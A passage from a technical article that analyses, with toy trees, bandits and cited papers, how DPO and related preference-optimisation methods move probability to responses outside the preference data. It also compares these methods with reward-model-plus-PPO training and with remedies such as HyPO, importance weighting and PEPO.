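| $a_2, a_2, a_2$ | $s_{13}$ | yes | none |
| paths to the other six leaves | | no | none |

No preference pair contains the path to $s_{13}$, so it is an unseen response by the definition used so far, even though the policy has already learned to produce it. After successful fine-tuning, this path would have about a third of the probability. Any plot that counts it as "out-of-distribution" therefore starts with substantial probability on unseen responses.

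The policy was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads the actions one at a time and uses the same weights at every step. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained it with the logistic loss of DPO, the squared loss of IPO and the hinge loss of SLiC, each at $\beta = 0.01$, 0.1 and 0.5.

### What the plots show

All three methods generally moved a large share of the probability to trajectories outside the pair, and concentrated it on a few of them. The chosen and rejected trajectories could both lose much of their probability during training. Trends were similar across the three values of $\beta$.

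DPO's results varied greatly from run to run. At $\beta = 0.1$, one run seemed to keep substantial probability on the chosen trajectory, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues warn that the DPO curves are noisy and plot three more runs to show it. They saw similar noise with IPO and SLiC. They attribute the variation to the loss having many solutions, which give different amounts of probability to unseen trajectories. This explanation is plausible, but the runs do not isolate that cause. With only one preference pair, every batch is the same, so the runs probably differ mainly in their random initial weights and the fine-tuned policies these produced.

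The results appear only as plots of probability against training steps, with no table of final values and no average unseen mass. They show that the effect can occur in a trained network, but not how large it typically is. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also argue that the ambiguity of the reward affects the policy less directly in standard RLHF, but they report no PPO run on the tree to test this.

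They do give a reason to expect the chosen trajectory to lose probability, based on an identity from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference policy, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. If the reference imitates only chosen responses, their average implicit reward must therefore fall. The main text of the tree paper describes fine-tuning on preferred responses, but the demonstrations listed in its appendix include the rejected trajectory and a third one. With these demonstrations, the rejected trajectory's loss of probability can account for the whole fall in the average. Suppose the reference gives each demonstration 1/3 and training changes this to 0.6 for the chosen, 0.1 for the rejected and 0.3 for the third. The average log-ratio is then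 −0.24, consistent with the identity, although the chosen trajectory has gained probability.

### The same tree with a table

A tabular policy for the tree has a free logit for each action at each state. Suppose it starts out uniform, so each leaf has probability 1/9, and ignore the last action for now. Let $\rho$ be the log-probability of the chosen path minus that of the rejected one. One unit step along the gradient of $\rho$ changes the logits as follows:

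- At $s_1$, $a_1$ rises by 1, $a_0$ falls by 1 and $a_2$ stays the same. Both paths pass through this state, so its normalising term cancels, as it does in a bandit.
- At $s_3$, which only the chosen path visits, $a_1$ rises by 2/3 and the other two actions fall by 1/3.
- At $s_2$, which only the rejected path visits, $a_0$ falls by 2/3 and the other two actions rise by 1/3.
- At $s_4$, nothing changes.

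Multiplying the new probabilities along each path gives:

| Leaves | Probability of each, before | Probability of each, after |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen leaf | 0.111 | 0.383 |
| Two other leaves that begin with $a_1$ | 0.111 | 0.141 |
| Three leaves that begin with $a_2$ | 0.111 | 0.082 |
| Two other leaves that begin with $a_0$ | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Rejected leaf | 0.111 | 0.014 |

The total probability of the unseen leaves falls from 0.778 to 0.603, or to about 0.63 when the same distance is covered in many small steps. Two unseen leaves gain probability because they share their first action with the chosen path. In a tabular bandit, all unseen responses change by the same factor, but in a tree, some can gain while others lose. If we think of the leaves as texts, a model that learns to prefer one answer also becomes more likely to write other answers with the same opening.

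This gain is small and eventually reverses. With small steps, the probability of each of the two leaves peaks at about 0.155 and then declines as the policy also learns to pick $a_1$ at $s_3$.

The experiment started from a fine-tuned policy rather than a uniform one. To approximate that start, suppose that fine-tuning leaves the first action uniform and gives the demonstrated second action a probability of 0.9 at each of $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$. Each demonstrated leaf then has probability 0.3. The same unit step raises the chosen leaf to 0.607 and lowers the rejected leaf to 0.080. The third demonstrated leaf falls to 0.220, and the total probability of the six leaves that no demonstration reached falls from 0.100 to 0.093.

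Training a tabular policy on this one pair always raises the probability of $a_1$ at $s_1$ and of every later action on the chosen path, whatever the starting policy. The reported drops in the chosen path's probability therefore require shared parameters. The growth in the probability of unseen paths very likely requires them too, although a tabular policy could show a temporary rise if fine-tuning had left the rejected path much more likely than the chosen one.

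### An action that changes nothing can change the result

The last action does not affect the leaf, but the loss includes its probability. The chosen path ends in $a_0$ at leaf $s_9$ and the rejected path ends in $a_0$ at leaf $s_5$, so a tabular policy also learns to favour $a_0$ at $s_9$ and avoid it at $s_5$. After one unit step from uniform, about 28% of the increase in $\rho$ comes from the last action.

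With shared parameters, the last action can make the chosen sequence less likely. Take an extreme case, a policy that uses the same three action probabilities at every step, whatever came before. The chosen sequence contains $a_1$ twice and the rejected one never does, so training raises the logit of $a_1$ and lowers that of $a_0$ by the same amount everywhere:

| Change in each logit | $a_1,a_1,a_0$ (chosen) | $a_1,a_1,a_1$ (unseen) | Leaf $s_9$, any last action |
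|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.443 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.651 | 0.751 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.858 | 0.903 |

The probabilities of full sequences seem to follow the pattern in the paper, with both members of the pair losing probability and one unseen trajectory gaining nearly all of it. But training has succeeded if we count by leaf, because the policy reaches the preferred leaf nine times in ten. The RNN in the experiment can tell states apart, so it does not necessarily behave this way. Still, anyone repeating the experiment should report probabilities by leaf or drop the last action from the loss.

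### Nine settings, one path

Similar trends across losses and values of $\beta$ may look like strong confirmation, but with a single pair they are what we should expect. The three losses share one path in a tabular bandit, and they share one in an RNN too, because the gradient of each loss $g$ is

$$\beta\, g'\big(\beta(\rho - \rho_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\nabla\rho$$

where $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the value of $\rho$ under the reference policy. The direction, $\nabla\rho$, depends only on the current weights, so small gradient steps from the same starting weights follow the same path in all nine settings. IPO and SLiC stop once $\rho$ has grown by $1/\beta$, which is 100, 10 or 2 for the three values of $\beta$, while DPO slows down but never stops.

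Optimisers with momentum or adaptive step sizes can depart from this path, and random initial weights put each run on a different path. Even so, the nine settings are closer to repeated runs of one experiment than to nine independent tests. The results for $\beta = 0.5$ do add information about timing, because IPO and SLiC stop at that setting once the odds of the chosen trajectory against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. If the trend is the same there, probability starts moving to unseen trajectories early in training.

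### Updating the reference policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and plotted means and standard deviations. Their RNN had a hidden vector of three numbers. They fine-tuned it for 50 epochs on the same three demonstrations, then trained it for 200 epochs on the same preference pair. They count seven of the nine trajectories as out of distribution, but note that one of the seven was in the fine-tuning data.

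With DPO and IPO, the probability of the seven trajectories rose on average. This average is better evidence of a systematic effect in a small RNN than the original plots are, because it does not depend on a few noisy runs.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested versions of these methods that change the reference policy during training. A *hard update* replaces the reference with the current policy every 8 steps. A *soft update* moves the reference's weights 60% of the way towards the policy's weights after every step. Both kinds of update reversed the result for DPO and IPO, so the chosen trajectory gained probability and the unseen ones lost it.

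Their explanation is that the DPO loss flattens as the margin grows, so a run that begins by lowering the probability of both trajectories has difficulty reversing the decrease. Making the current policy the new reference resets the margin to zero and restores the curvature of the loss.

The common path suggests a more specific version of this explanation. The direction $\nabla\rho$ does not depend on the reference, so updating the reference cannot redirect gradient descent on one pair towards a different policy. It can only keep the gradient large or, for IPO, move the target further away, so that training gets further along the same path. If this is right, the rise in unseen mass was a temporary phase that ordinary DPO had not left after 200 epochs. The shared-vector example follows this pattern when its output weights are also trained, with the unseen response leading at first and the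 chosen one overtaking it only when the loss is almost zero. A longer DPO run, or one with a learning rate that grows as the loss shrinks, would test this explanation. An adaptive optimiser could also account for part of the difference, but Gorbatovski and colleagues do not give the optimiser, learning rate or $\beta$ for the tree.

The reversal has a drawback for IPO. IPO's fixed target keeps the policy near the reference, but it no longer limits how far the policy can move if the reference follows the policy.

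### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) showed no such effect in the tree. The chosen trajectory gained probability whether or not Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the reference. Let $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The KTO loss is

$$\lambda_w\,\sigma(z - \hat r_w) + \lambda_l\,\sigma(\hat r_l - z)$$

where $z$ is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference, and $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set the weight of each term.

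Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the result to the rising probability of the chosen trajectory, which leaves less for the others. The form of the loss suggests why it rises. DPO depends only on the difference $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$, whereas KTO scores each response separately. Compare two policies, with $\lambda_w = \lambda_l = 1$ and $z$ held at zero for simplicity:

| $\hat r_w$ | $\hat r_l$ | DPO loss | KTO loss |
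|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.127 | 0.538 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.127 | 0.778 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies, but KTO penalises the one that has made the chosen response less likely. If the implicit rewards of both responses fall and the rejected response's reward falls further, the KTO gradient also puts more weight on raising the probability of the chosen response than on lowering that of the rejected one. KTO can therefore follow a different path from the one that DPO, IPO and SLiC share.

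None of this adds a term for unseen trajectories to the loss, except through $z$. In the tree, KTO limits their gains by keeping the chosen trajectory's probability up. The tree is also a poor guide to which methods need a moving reference, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that updating the reference often helped KTO on language tasks too.

### Bootstrapping from unseen tokens

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues propose a further cause, borrowed from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. A common method there, called *bootstrapping*, estimates an action's value partly from the estimated values of the actions that could follow it. If the data never contain one of those later actions, its estimated value may be badly wrong, and the error carries over to the estimates for earlier actions.

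DPO trains no separate value estimates, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that a language model's logits can be read as such estimates. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* writes the relation in a convenient form. Let $q(s,a)$ be the final reward if action $a$ completes the response, and otherwise the value $V$ of the state that $a$ leads to. Then

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$$

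The sum runs over every possible next token, including those that never follow this text in the data. $V$ is close to the reference-weighted average of the next values when $\beta$ is large, and approaches the largest of them as $\beta$ shrinks. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues conclude that a small $\beta$ makes the estimates more optimistic and increases bootstrapping from unseen tokens.

The tree can illustrate this. Suppose the reference is uniform and all nine leaves deserve a reward of 0, but one unseen leaf below $s_4$ has a mistaken reward of 1:

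| $\beta$ | Value of $s_4$ | Probability of $a_2$ at the start | Probability of the overrated leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.453 | 0.440 | 0.254 |
| 0.5 | 0.570 | 0.610 | 0.480 |
| 0.1 | 0.890 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

An error two steps ahead changes the first action, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it almost entirely determines that action. But the bandit formula gives the same last column for nine complete responses, one of them overrated. The token-level account describes how an error in the reward of a response spreads back through its tokens, without explaining where the error comes from.

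The published experiment does not test this account. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any language model's logits are the optimal values for some reward function. The relation therefore holds for the fine-tuned RNN before it has trained on any preference. It also holds for the tabular policy, which gives unseen trajectories less probability after training on the same data. So the relation cannot by itself explain why only the RNN shifts probability to them.

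Under this account, unseen trajectories should gain more when $\beta$ is small, but the plots show similar trends at all three values of $\beta$. This is only weak evidence against the account, because the prediction assumes that the values $q$ stay the same as $\beta$ shrinks, which requires the logits to grow in proportion to $1/\beta$. With one unanimous pair, DPO has no finite target that would produce this growth, and $\beta$ mainly changes the speed of training. A proper test would need divided labels, so that $\beta$ affects the policy DPO converges to, and a tabular policy trained on the same pairs for comparison. If the network then put more mass on unseen trajectories than the tabular policy did at small $\beta$, that would be evidence of value errors that the tabular policy does not have.

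## What a reward model and PPO change in the same examples

For a tabular policy, DPO and the reward-model pipeline reach the same policy if the reward table starts at zero and the second stage is exact. Yet PPO learned the optimal policy in the 8-by-8 test of Xu and colleagues, where DPO had raised several uncovered responses. Such an advantage could have four sources:

- a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples
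- a reward model that generalises differently from the policy
- extra prompts that have no labels
- optimisation that stops before it reaches the optimum

Small examples can separate these. The calculations below are original except where a source is cited.

### How much the KL penalty protects

PPO's KL penalty subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled response. If the reference policy is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), $\beta = 0.1$, and the trained policy has drifted to (0.1, 0, 0.9), then nine in ten samples are $y_3$, and the penalty lowers the reward of each by $0.1 \times \log 9 = 0.22$. DPO trained on a comparison of $y_1$ with $y_2$ has no such penalty.

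However, the penalty is only $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$ even for a policy that always picks $y_3$. If the reward model overrates $y_3$ by more than that, the penalty may not prevent the policy from choosing it.

Suppose judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ in 88% of comparisons and the reward model fits this with scores of 1 and −1. No comparison includes $y_3$, so its score can be anything.

| Score of $y_3$ | $y_1$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $y_3$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $y_3$ at $\beta = 1$ |
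|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

These are exact optima of the KL-penalised objective. Tabular DPO also reaches the policy in the first row at $\beta = 0.1$, because a reward table that starts at zero keeps the score of $y_3$ at zero. In the last row, scoring the unseen response only 0.2 above $y_1$ makes it the most likely response. If its true reward is −3, the expected true reward falls from −0.30 under the reference to −1.49.

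Real reward models make errors of this kind. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how often a reward model agreed with a stronger "gold" model used in place of human judges. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that the distribution of the reward model's training data would never produce at that point. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between supported responses, but on only 58.10% of those between unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses also grew during reinforcement learning. Their remedy assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens, which a KL penalty does not do.

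### A linear reward model makes the same extrapolation

The shared-vector example gave the chosen, rejected and unseen responses the weights (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2). Training only the hidden vector with DPO raised the unseen response fastest. We can use these weights as features for a linear reward model, $r(y) = v \cdot w_y$, and train $v$ from zero on the same pair.

The gradient moves $v$ along the difference between the chosen and rejected features, which is (0, 1). If judges prefer the chosen response three times in four, training stops at $v = (0, \log 3)$. The rewards are then 1.099 for the chosen response, 0 for the rejected one and 2.197 for the unseen one.

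With a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, the pipeline's optimum is (0.231, 0.077, 0.692). DPO reaches the same policy because its hidden vector also stops at $(0, \log 3)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, both methods give the unseen response a probability above 99.99%. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* states more generally that when reward and policy are linear in the same features of complete responses, they have the same optimal parameters and need the same amount of data.

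The labels do not show whether this extrapolation is right, because they determine only the second entry of $v$. The first stays at zero because training started there. If the true weights are $(3, \log 3)$, the true rewards are 4.10, 3 and 2.20. These rewards produce the same labels, but the unseen response is now the worst of the three, and both methods would lower the expected reward from 3.10 to 2.70.

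A reward model with different features can give a different answer. The table keeps the features of the two compared responses and changes only the second feature of the unseen one:

| Second feature of the unseen response | Learned reward | Probability at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.197 | 0.692 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| −1 | −1.099 | 0.077 |

Replacing DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model helps only if the reward model represents the unseen response better than the policy does.

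### Extra prompts and unfinished training

PPO doesn't need labels for its prompts, so a developer can add prompts that no judge has seen. Suppose judges compare a polite answer with a curt one for prompt A and prefer the polite answer three times out of four. Prompt B has no comparisons. The reference model gives both answers probability 0.5 on both prompts, and the policy has separate logits for each prompt. The reward model has a single weight for politeness, which training sets to $\log 3$.

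DPO never changes the policy on prompt B, but PPO at $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of the polite answer there to 0.75 if B is among its training prompts. This is an improvement if judges value politeness on B, but a mistake if B asks for a one-word reply. Training on extra prompts applies the reward model's generalisation, good or bad, to more of the policy, though the prompts contain no information about quality.

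PPO can look safer than its reward model if training stops too early. With the earlier scores (1, −1, 1.2) and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 62%. But five steps of exact gradient ascent on the logits, with a learning rate of 1, produce the policy (0.85, 0.07, 0.08). The probability of $y_3$ has fallen from its starting value of 0.10, even though $y_3$ has the highest score. Each logit's gradient is proportional to the response's current probability, so the logits of common responses change first. $y_3$ becomes the most probable response only after dozens more steps. An experimenter who stopped after five might wrongly attribute the low probability of $y_3$ to the KL penalty.

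### Coverage: what DPO and the pipeline need

Song and colleagues explain PPO's advantage by how well the reference policy covers other policies. DPO needs a bound on $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every policy, while training a reward model and then running PPO needs one only for policies near the reference. Their counterexample for DPO improves on that of Xu and colleagues because the rewards are finite and the implicit reward is nearly correct on every response the reference policy can produce.

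Suppose the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), $\beta = 1$, and the true rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are $\log 1.5$ and $\log 0.5$. The optimal policy is then (0.75, 0.25, 0). If the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by 0.01, their probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.01}$, which leaves about 0.01 for $y_3$. The odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ are still 3 to 1, so the DPO loss is unchanged. But the reference never produces $y_3$, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

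An error of $\delta$ in both implicit rewards frees a probability of $1 - e^{-\delta/\beta}$. This is 0.63 when $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so small errors can matter when $\beta$ is small. The infinite loss depends on the reference giving $y_3$ zero probability. If the reference gave $y_3$ a probability of one in a million and the true reward of $y_3$ were 0, the policy that gives it probability 0.01 would fall short of the optimum by only 0.08.

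The guarantee for RLHF depends on a further assumption. Song and colleagues concede that the same counterexample defeats the pipeline if the reward model gives $y_3$ an unbounded score. They therefore assume that all learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can enforce by clipping or normalising scores. They see no natural way to bound DPO's implicit reward like this, because it is the log of a probability ratio. Under their assumption, the pipeline's policy satisfies

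$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

If the reward's average squared error on reference samples is $\varepsilon$, each method's shortfall is at most on the order of its coverage constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The pipeline's constant is never larger than DPO's.

It may be no smaller either. In the reward-score example, the scores lie within 1.2 of zero and $\beta = 0.1$, so the bound on the KL divergence is 24. No policy in that example can have a divergence above $\log 10 = 2.3$, so every policy is within the bound. Both constants therefore equal 10, and the theory gives the pipeline no advantage. This fits the table above, where a bounded score of 1.2 was enough to move most of the probability to $y_3$. The bound can rule out more policies when texts are long. A model that always wrote the same 200-token answer could have a divergence of about 139 from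 a reference that gives each token a probability of one half, which would exceed a bound of 24.

### HyPO: DPO with a sampled penalty

Song and colleagues also propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which isolates the first of the four possible sources. HyPO adds a KL penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, to the ordinary DPO loss and estimates the penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. It uses the prompts in the preference dataset and doesn't need a reward model or labels for the new samples.

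They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge and three random seeds:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, HyPO scored 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. On MT-Bench, DPO reduced the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO scored 8.09.

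A sampled penalty therefore helped without a reward model. But HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below PPO's, and Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function may generalise better. The table also does not show whether DPO with a larger $\beta$ could have reduced the KL divergence as much.

What would the penalty do with an unseen response in a table? Let $u$ be the unseen mass, $c$ its value under the reference, and $k$ the KL divergence between the policy and the reference when both are restricted to the compared pair. Then

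$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = u\log\frac{u}{c} + (1-u)\log\frac{1-u}{1-c} + (1-u)\,k$$

The DPO loss fixes the odds within the pair, and so fixes $k$, but leaves $u$ free. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$\frac{u}{1-u} = \frac{c}{1-c}\; e^{k}$$

A small penalty thus selects a single policy from those that minimise the DPO loss. Since $k$ is positive whenever training has changed the odds, the selected policy puts more probability on unseen responses than the reference does. Moving probability away from the pair reduces the penalty for changing the odds within it.

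The offline form of *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a term that rewards high log-probability on responses from a chosen distribution. If that distribution is the reference, the term becomes a penalty on the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which developers can estimate with samples from the reference alone. For fixed odds within the pair, this penalty is smallest at $u = c$, which leaves the unseen mass unchanged.

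The table shows the final probability of $y_3$ in two examples with $\beta = 0.1$, assuming that training converges and that the extra penalty is too weak to change the odds within the pair.

| Method | Reference (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), 88% of labels for $y_1$ | Reference (0.0001, 0.6, 0.3999), 70% of labels for $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from the reference | 0.00001 | 0.96 |
| With a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.18 | 0.94 |
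| With a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The sampled penalty rules out extreme solutions such as 0.9 on $y_3$ in the first example, but it hardly changes the 96% that DPO reaches in the second. The opposite penalty prevents that rise, but neither penalty depends on the quality of $y_3$, so the opposite penalty would prevent the rise just as strongly if $y_3$ were the best response.

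### When falling likelihoods are correct

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Song and colleagues argue that this can be desirable, because a policy that learns to prefer a better response outside the data must lower the total probability of the responses in the data.

The construction uses the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, a uniform reference, and comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ only. The true reward weights are printed as (10, 1), which makes $y_1$ the best response and contradicts the claim. Swapping the weights gives the intended result, with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10 and an optimum at $\beta = 1$ of about (0.0001, 0.011, 0.989). At this optimum, $y_1$ and $y_2$ lose nearly all their probability to $y_3$, which appears in no comparison but has the highest true reward.

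The data justify the extrapolation here because the features of $y_2$ lie halfway between those of $y_1$ and $y_3$. If rewards are linear, $y_3$ must beat $y_2$ by exactly as much as $y_2$ beats $y_1$. In the shared-vector example the three sets of features do not lie on a line, so one comparison does not determine the reward of the unseen response. Song and colleagues define coverage for linear models by whether the features in the data span the space. The shared-vector features do span it, but comparisons depend on the differences between features.

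A larger simulation had 100 responses and 16 features. Its 10,000 comparisons came from the first 50 responses, and the data left out the best response. DPO and the reward-model pipeline both lowered the probability of preferred responses and raised the probability of the best response.

A companion run without the shared features had 500 responses and compared only the first half. The average probability of the other half rose, which Song and colleagues describe as a danger because those responses could have any reward. The bound derived for the 8-by-8 experiment rules out such a rise for plain gradient descent on a softmax table with a uniform reference. The paper does not give this run's starting policy, and an uneven one could explain the result. Alternatively, the run may have reused the policy formula printed for the 100-response simulation, which lacks the exponential of a softmax.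 Each comparison would then take more from a low-probability response than it adds to a high-probability one, and the unseen half would gain.

### When the reward model or the policy is too weak

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the two methods when either the reward model or the policy cannot represent what it should learn. Its main results assume unlimited comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy. The data therefore includes every response the reference policy can produce, and any difference between the methods comes from the limits of the networks.

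| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | pipeline at least as good | either may win |

In the lower left, the pipeline learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available, whereas DPO compromises between comparisons. In the upper right, the pipeline optimises a faulty reward that DPO never uses. When the reward model and the policy are both too weak but can express the same reward functions, the two methods perform equally well. The linear reward model on shared features is one such case, so switching methods there made no difference.

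*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large on a safety dataset, using another model as the true reward. Freezing the first half of the policy's layers favoured the pipeline. Training the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model favoured DPO. With both restrictions, the pipeline did worse. The DPO runs were online, collecting labels for new samples during training, so they do not show how DPO would have done on fixed pairs.

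A second argument is that a reward model can need less data than DPO. A reward model scores a finished text, but a policy must choose each token, and the best choice depends on the value of everything that could follow, so the policy's target is more complicated than the reward. For a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token, the paper proves that with $n$ comparisons the reward model's error is of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is of order $d/n$. For $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000.

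The smaller error requires an estimator that limits the number of features it uses, which takes a lot of computation. The paper's less demanding estimator has an error bound of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The paper's lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and in that range the less demanding estimator's bound is no better than $d/n$, so the theorem does not establish an advantage for the method developers could easily use. In the experiments, though, ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

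### Importance weights

Other methods try to reproduce the effect of sampling from the policy without actually sampling from it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) start from the second-order term in an expansion of the DPO loss, which is the squared difference between the two log-ratios. The gradient of this term matches that of the KL penalty if the pairs come from the current policy, but not once the policy has moved away from the distribution that supplied them.

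They correct for this by multiplying each pair's update by

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

This is importance sampling, which reweights data from one distribution to estimate an average under another. The method assumes that the pairs come from the reference and that the policy and reference can produce the same responses. To keep a few pairs from dominating, it also caps the weight. (The printed formula takes a maximum, but a cap requires a minimum.)

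In a bandit with four actions, Nguyen and colleagues compared gradient directions for $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. At small $\beta$, where the policy is far from the reference, the unweighted term could point against the KL gradient. The weighted term stayed closely aligned with it.

With a single pair, however, the weights only rescale the gradient, so small steps follow the same path at a different speed. In the shared-vector example with a uniform reference, the weight is 0.20 when the unseen response's probability reaches 0.665, and 0.017 when it reaches 0.867. Training slows sharply, but only after the unseen response has gained most of the probability. Nguyen and colleagues describe this effect as implicit early stopping. With many pairs, the weights also change which comparisons matter most, so training can take a different path.

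On the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, GPT-4 preferred the weighted method's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO. In the summarisation test with weak regularisation, the method kept the policy much closer to the reference and avoided DPO's late decline. *WPO* (2024) applies a related idea to pairs written by other models, giving more weight to those the current policy is likely to produce.

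### Pessimism about uncertain responses

An importance weight still does not account for uncertainty about a response's reward. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that DPO and RLHF both optimise an estimated reward as if it were exact. A *pessimistic* method prefers a response with a reliable reward estimate to one with a slightly higher but uncertain estimate.

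PEPO splits the preference data into $L$ parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, with a shift in the loss that makes the estimated reward gaps more conservative. To generate text, it scores each response by its lowest probability under any of the policies, after adjusting for differences in scale between them, so a response is likely only if it is likely under all of them. The policies share a frozen base model and differ only in small adapters, so the extra memory is modest.

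In the tabular setting, PEPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. Barla and colleagues use a bandit with three actions, of which the second is best. The actions appear in the data with probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. A policy that always picks the second action has a coverage coefficient of $1/0.93 = 1.08$, while one that always picks the third has $1/0.03 = 33$. PEPO's guarantee depends on the coefficient of 1.08, while DPO's depends on the largest coefficient over all policies.

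When the reference matched the data, PEPO and χ²PO, an earlier pessimistic method, both beat DPO. Barla and colleagues then changed the reference, but not the data, so that it put 99.95% of its probability on a bad action. χ²PO failed because it infers uncertainty from the reference and so treated the best action as uncertain. PEPO still found that action, given enough data.

They also trained language models on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many different models. Against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, each method's best checkpoint won as follows:

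| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with a fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped, whereas PEPO's levelled off when $L$ was 2 or 3, depending on the model.

Every action in the three-action test appeared in some comparisons, even if rarely. PEPO has more difficulty with a response $y_3$ that appears in none. Tabular members that start from the same reference all leave the logit of $y_3$ unchanged, so they agree on it even though its reward is unknown. The cautious shift does not help either, because PEPO sets it to zero for pairs that never occur. The training objective then constrains $y_3$ only by limiting the size of reward gaps, so any caution must come from how the optimiser chooses among equally good solutions. Members built from neural networks may disagree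 about such a response, but the guarantee does not cover them.

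## What the toy results do and do not show about language models

Xu and colleagues use their three-action bandit and 8-by-8 table to warn that DPO is prone to produce policies that favour out-of-distribution responses. Applying that warning to language models requires five premises.

1. Preference data leave almost every possible response to a prompt without a comparison.
2. The DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of those responses.
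3. Training moves probability from the compared responses to the others.
4. The responses that gain are worse than the ones that lose.
5. A reward model and PPO, given the same data, would have avoided the damage.

The first premise is true of every real dataset. The second is true of the loss, although training still changes the probabilities of uncompared responses because the network's parameters are shared. The other three need evidence from language models. The calculations below are original except where a source is cited.

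### Almost all the probability is unseen from the start

If a preference pair contains two ordinary 200-token answers, each with the probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$ calculated earlier, the unseen mass before training equals 1 when rounded to 59 decimal places. Even a billionfold change in the answers' probabilities moves the unseen mass too little for any user to notice. It rises by about $10^{-60}$ if training makes both answers a billion times less likely, and falls by about $6 \times 10^{-52}$ if training makes the chosen answer a billion times more likely.

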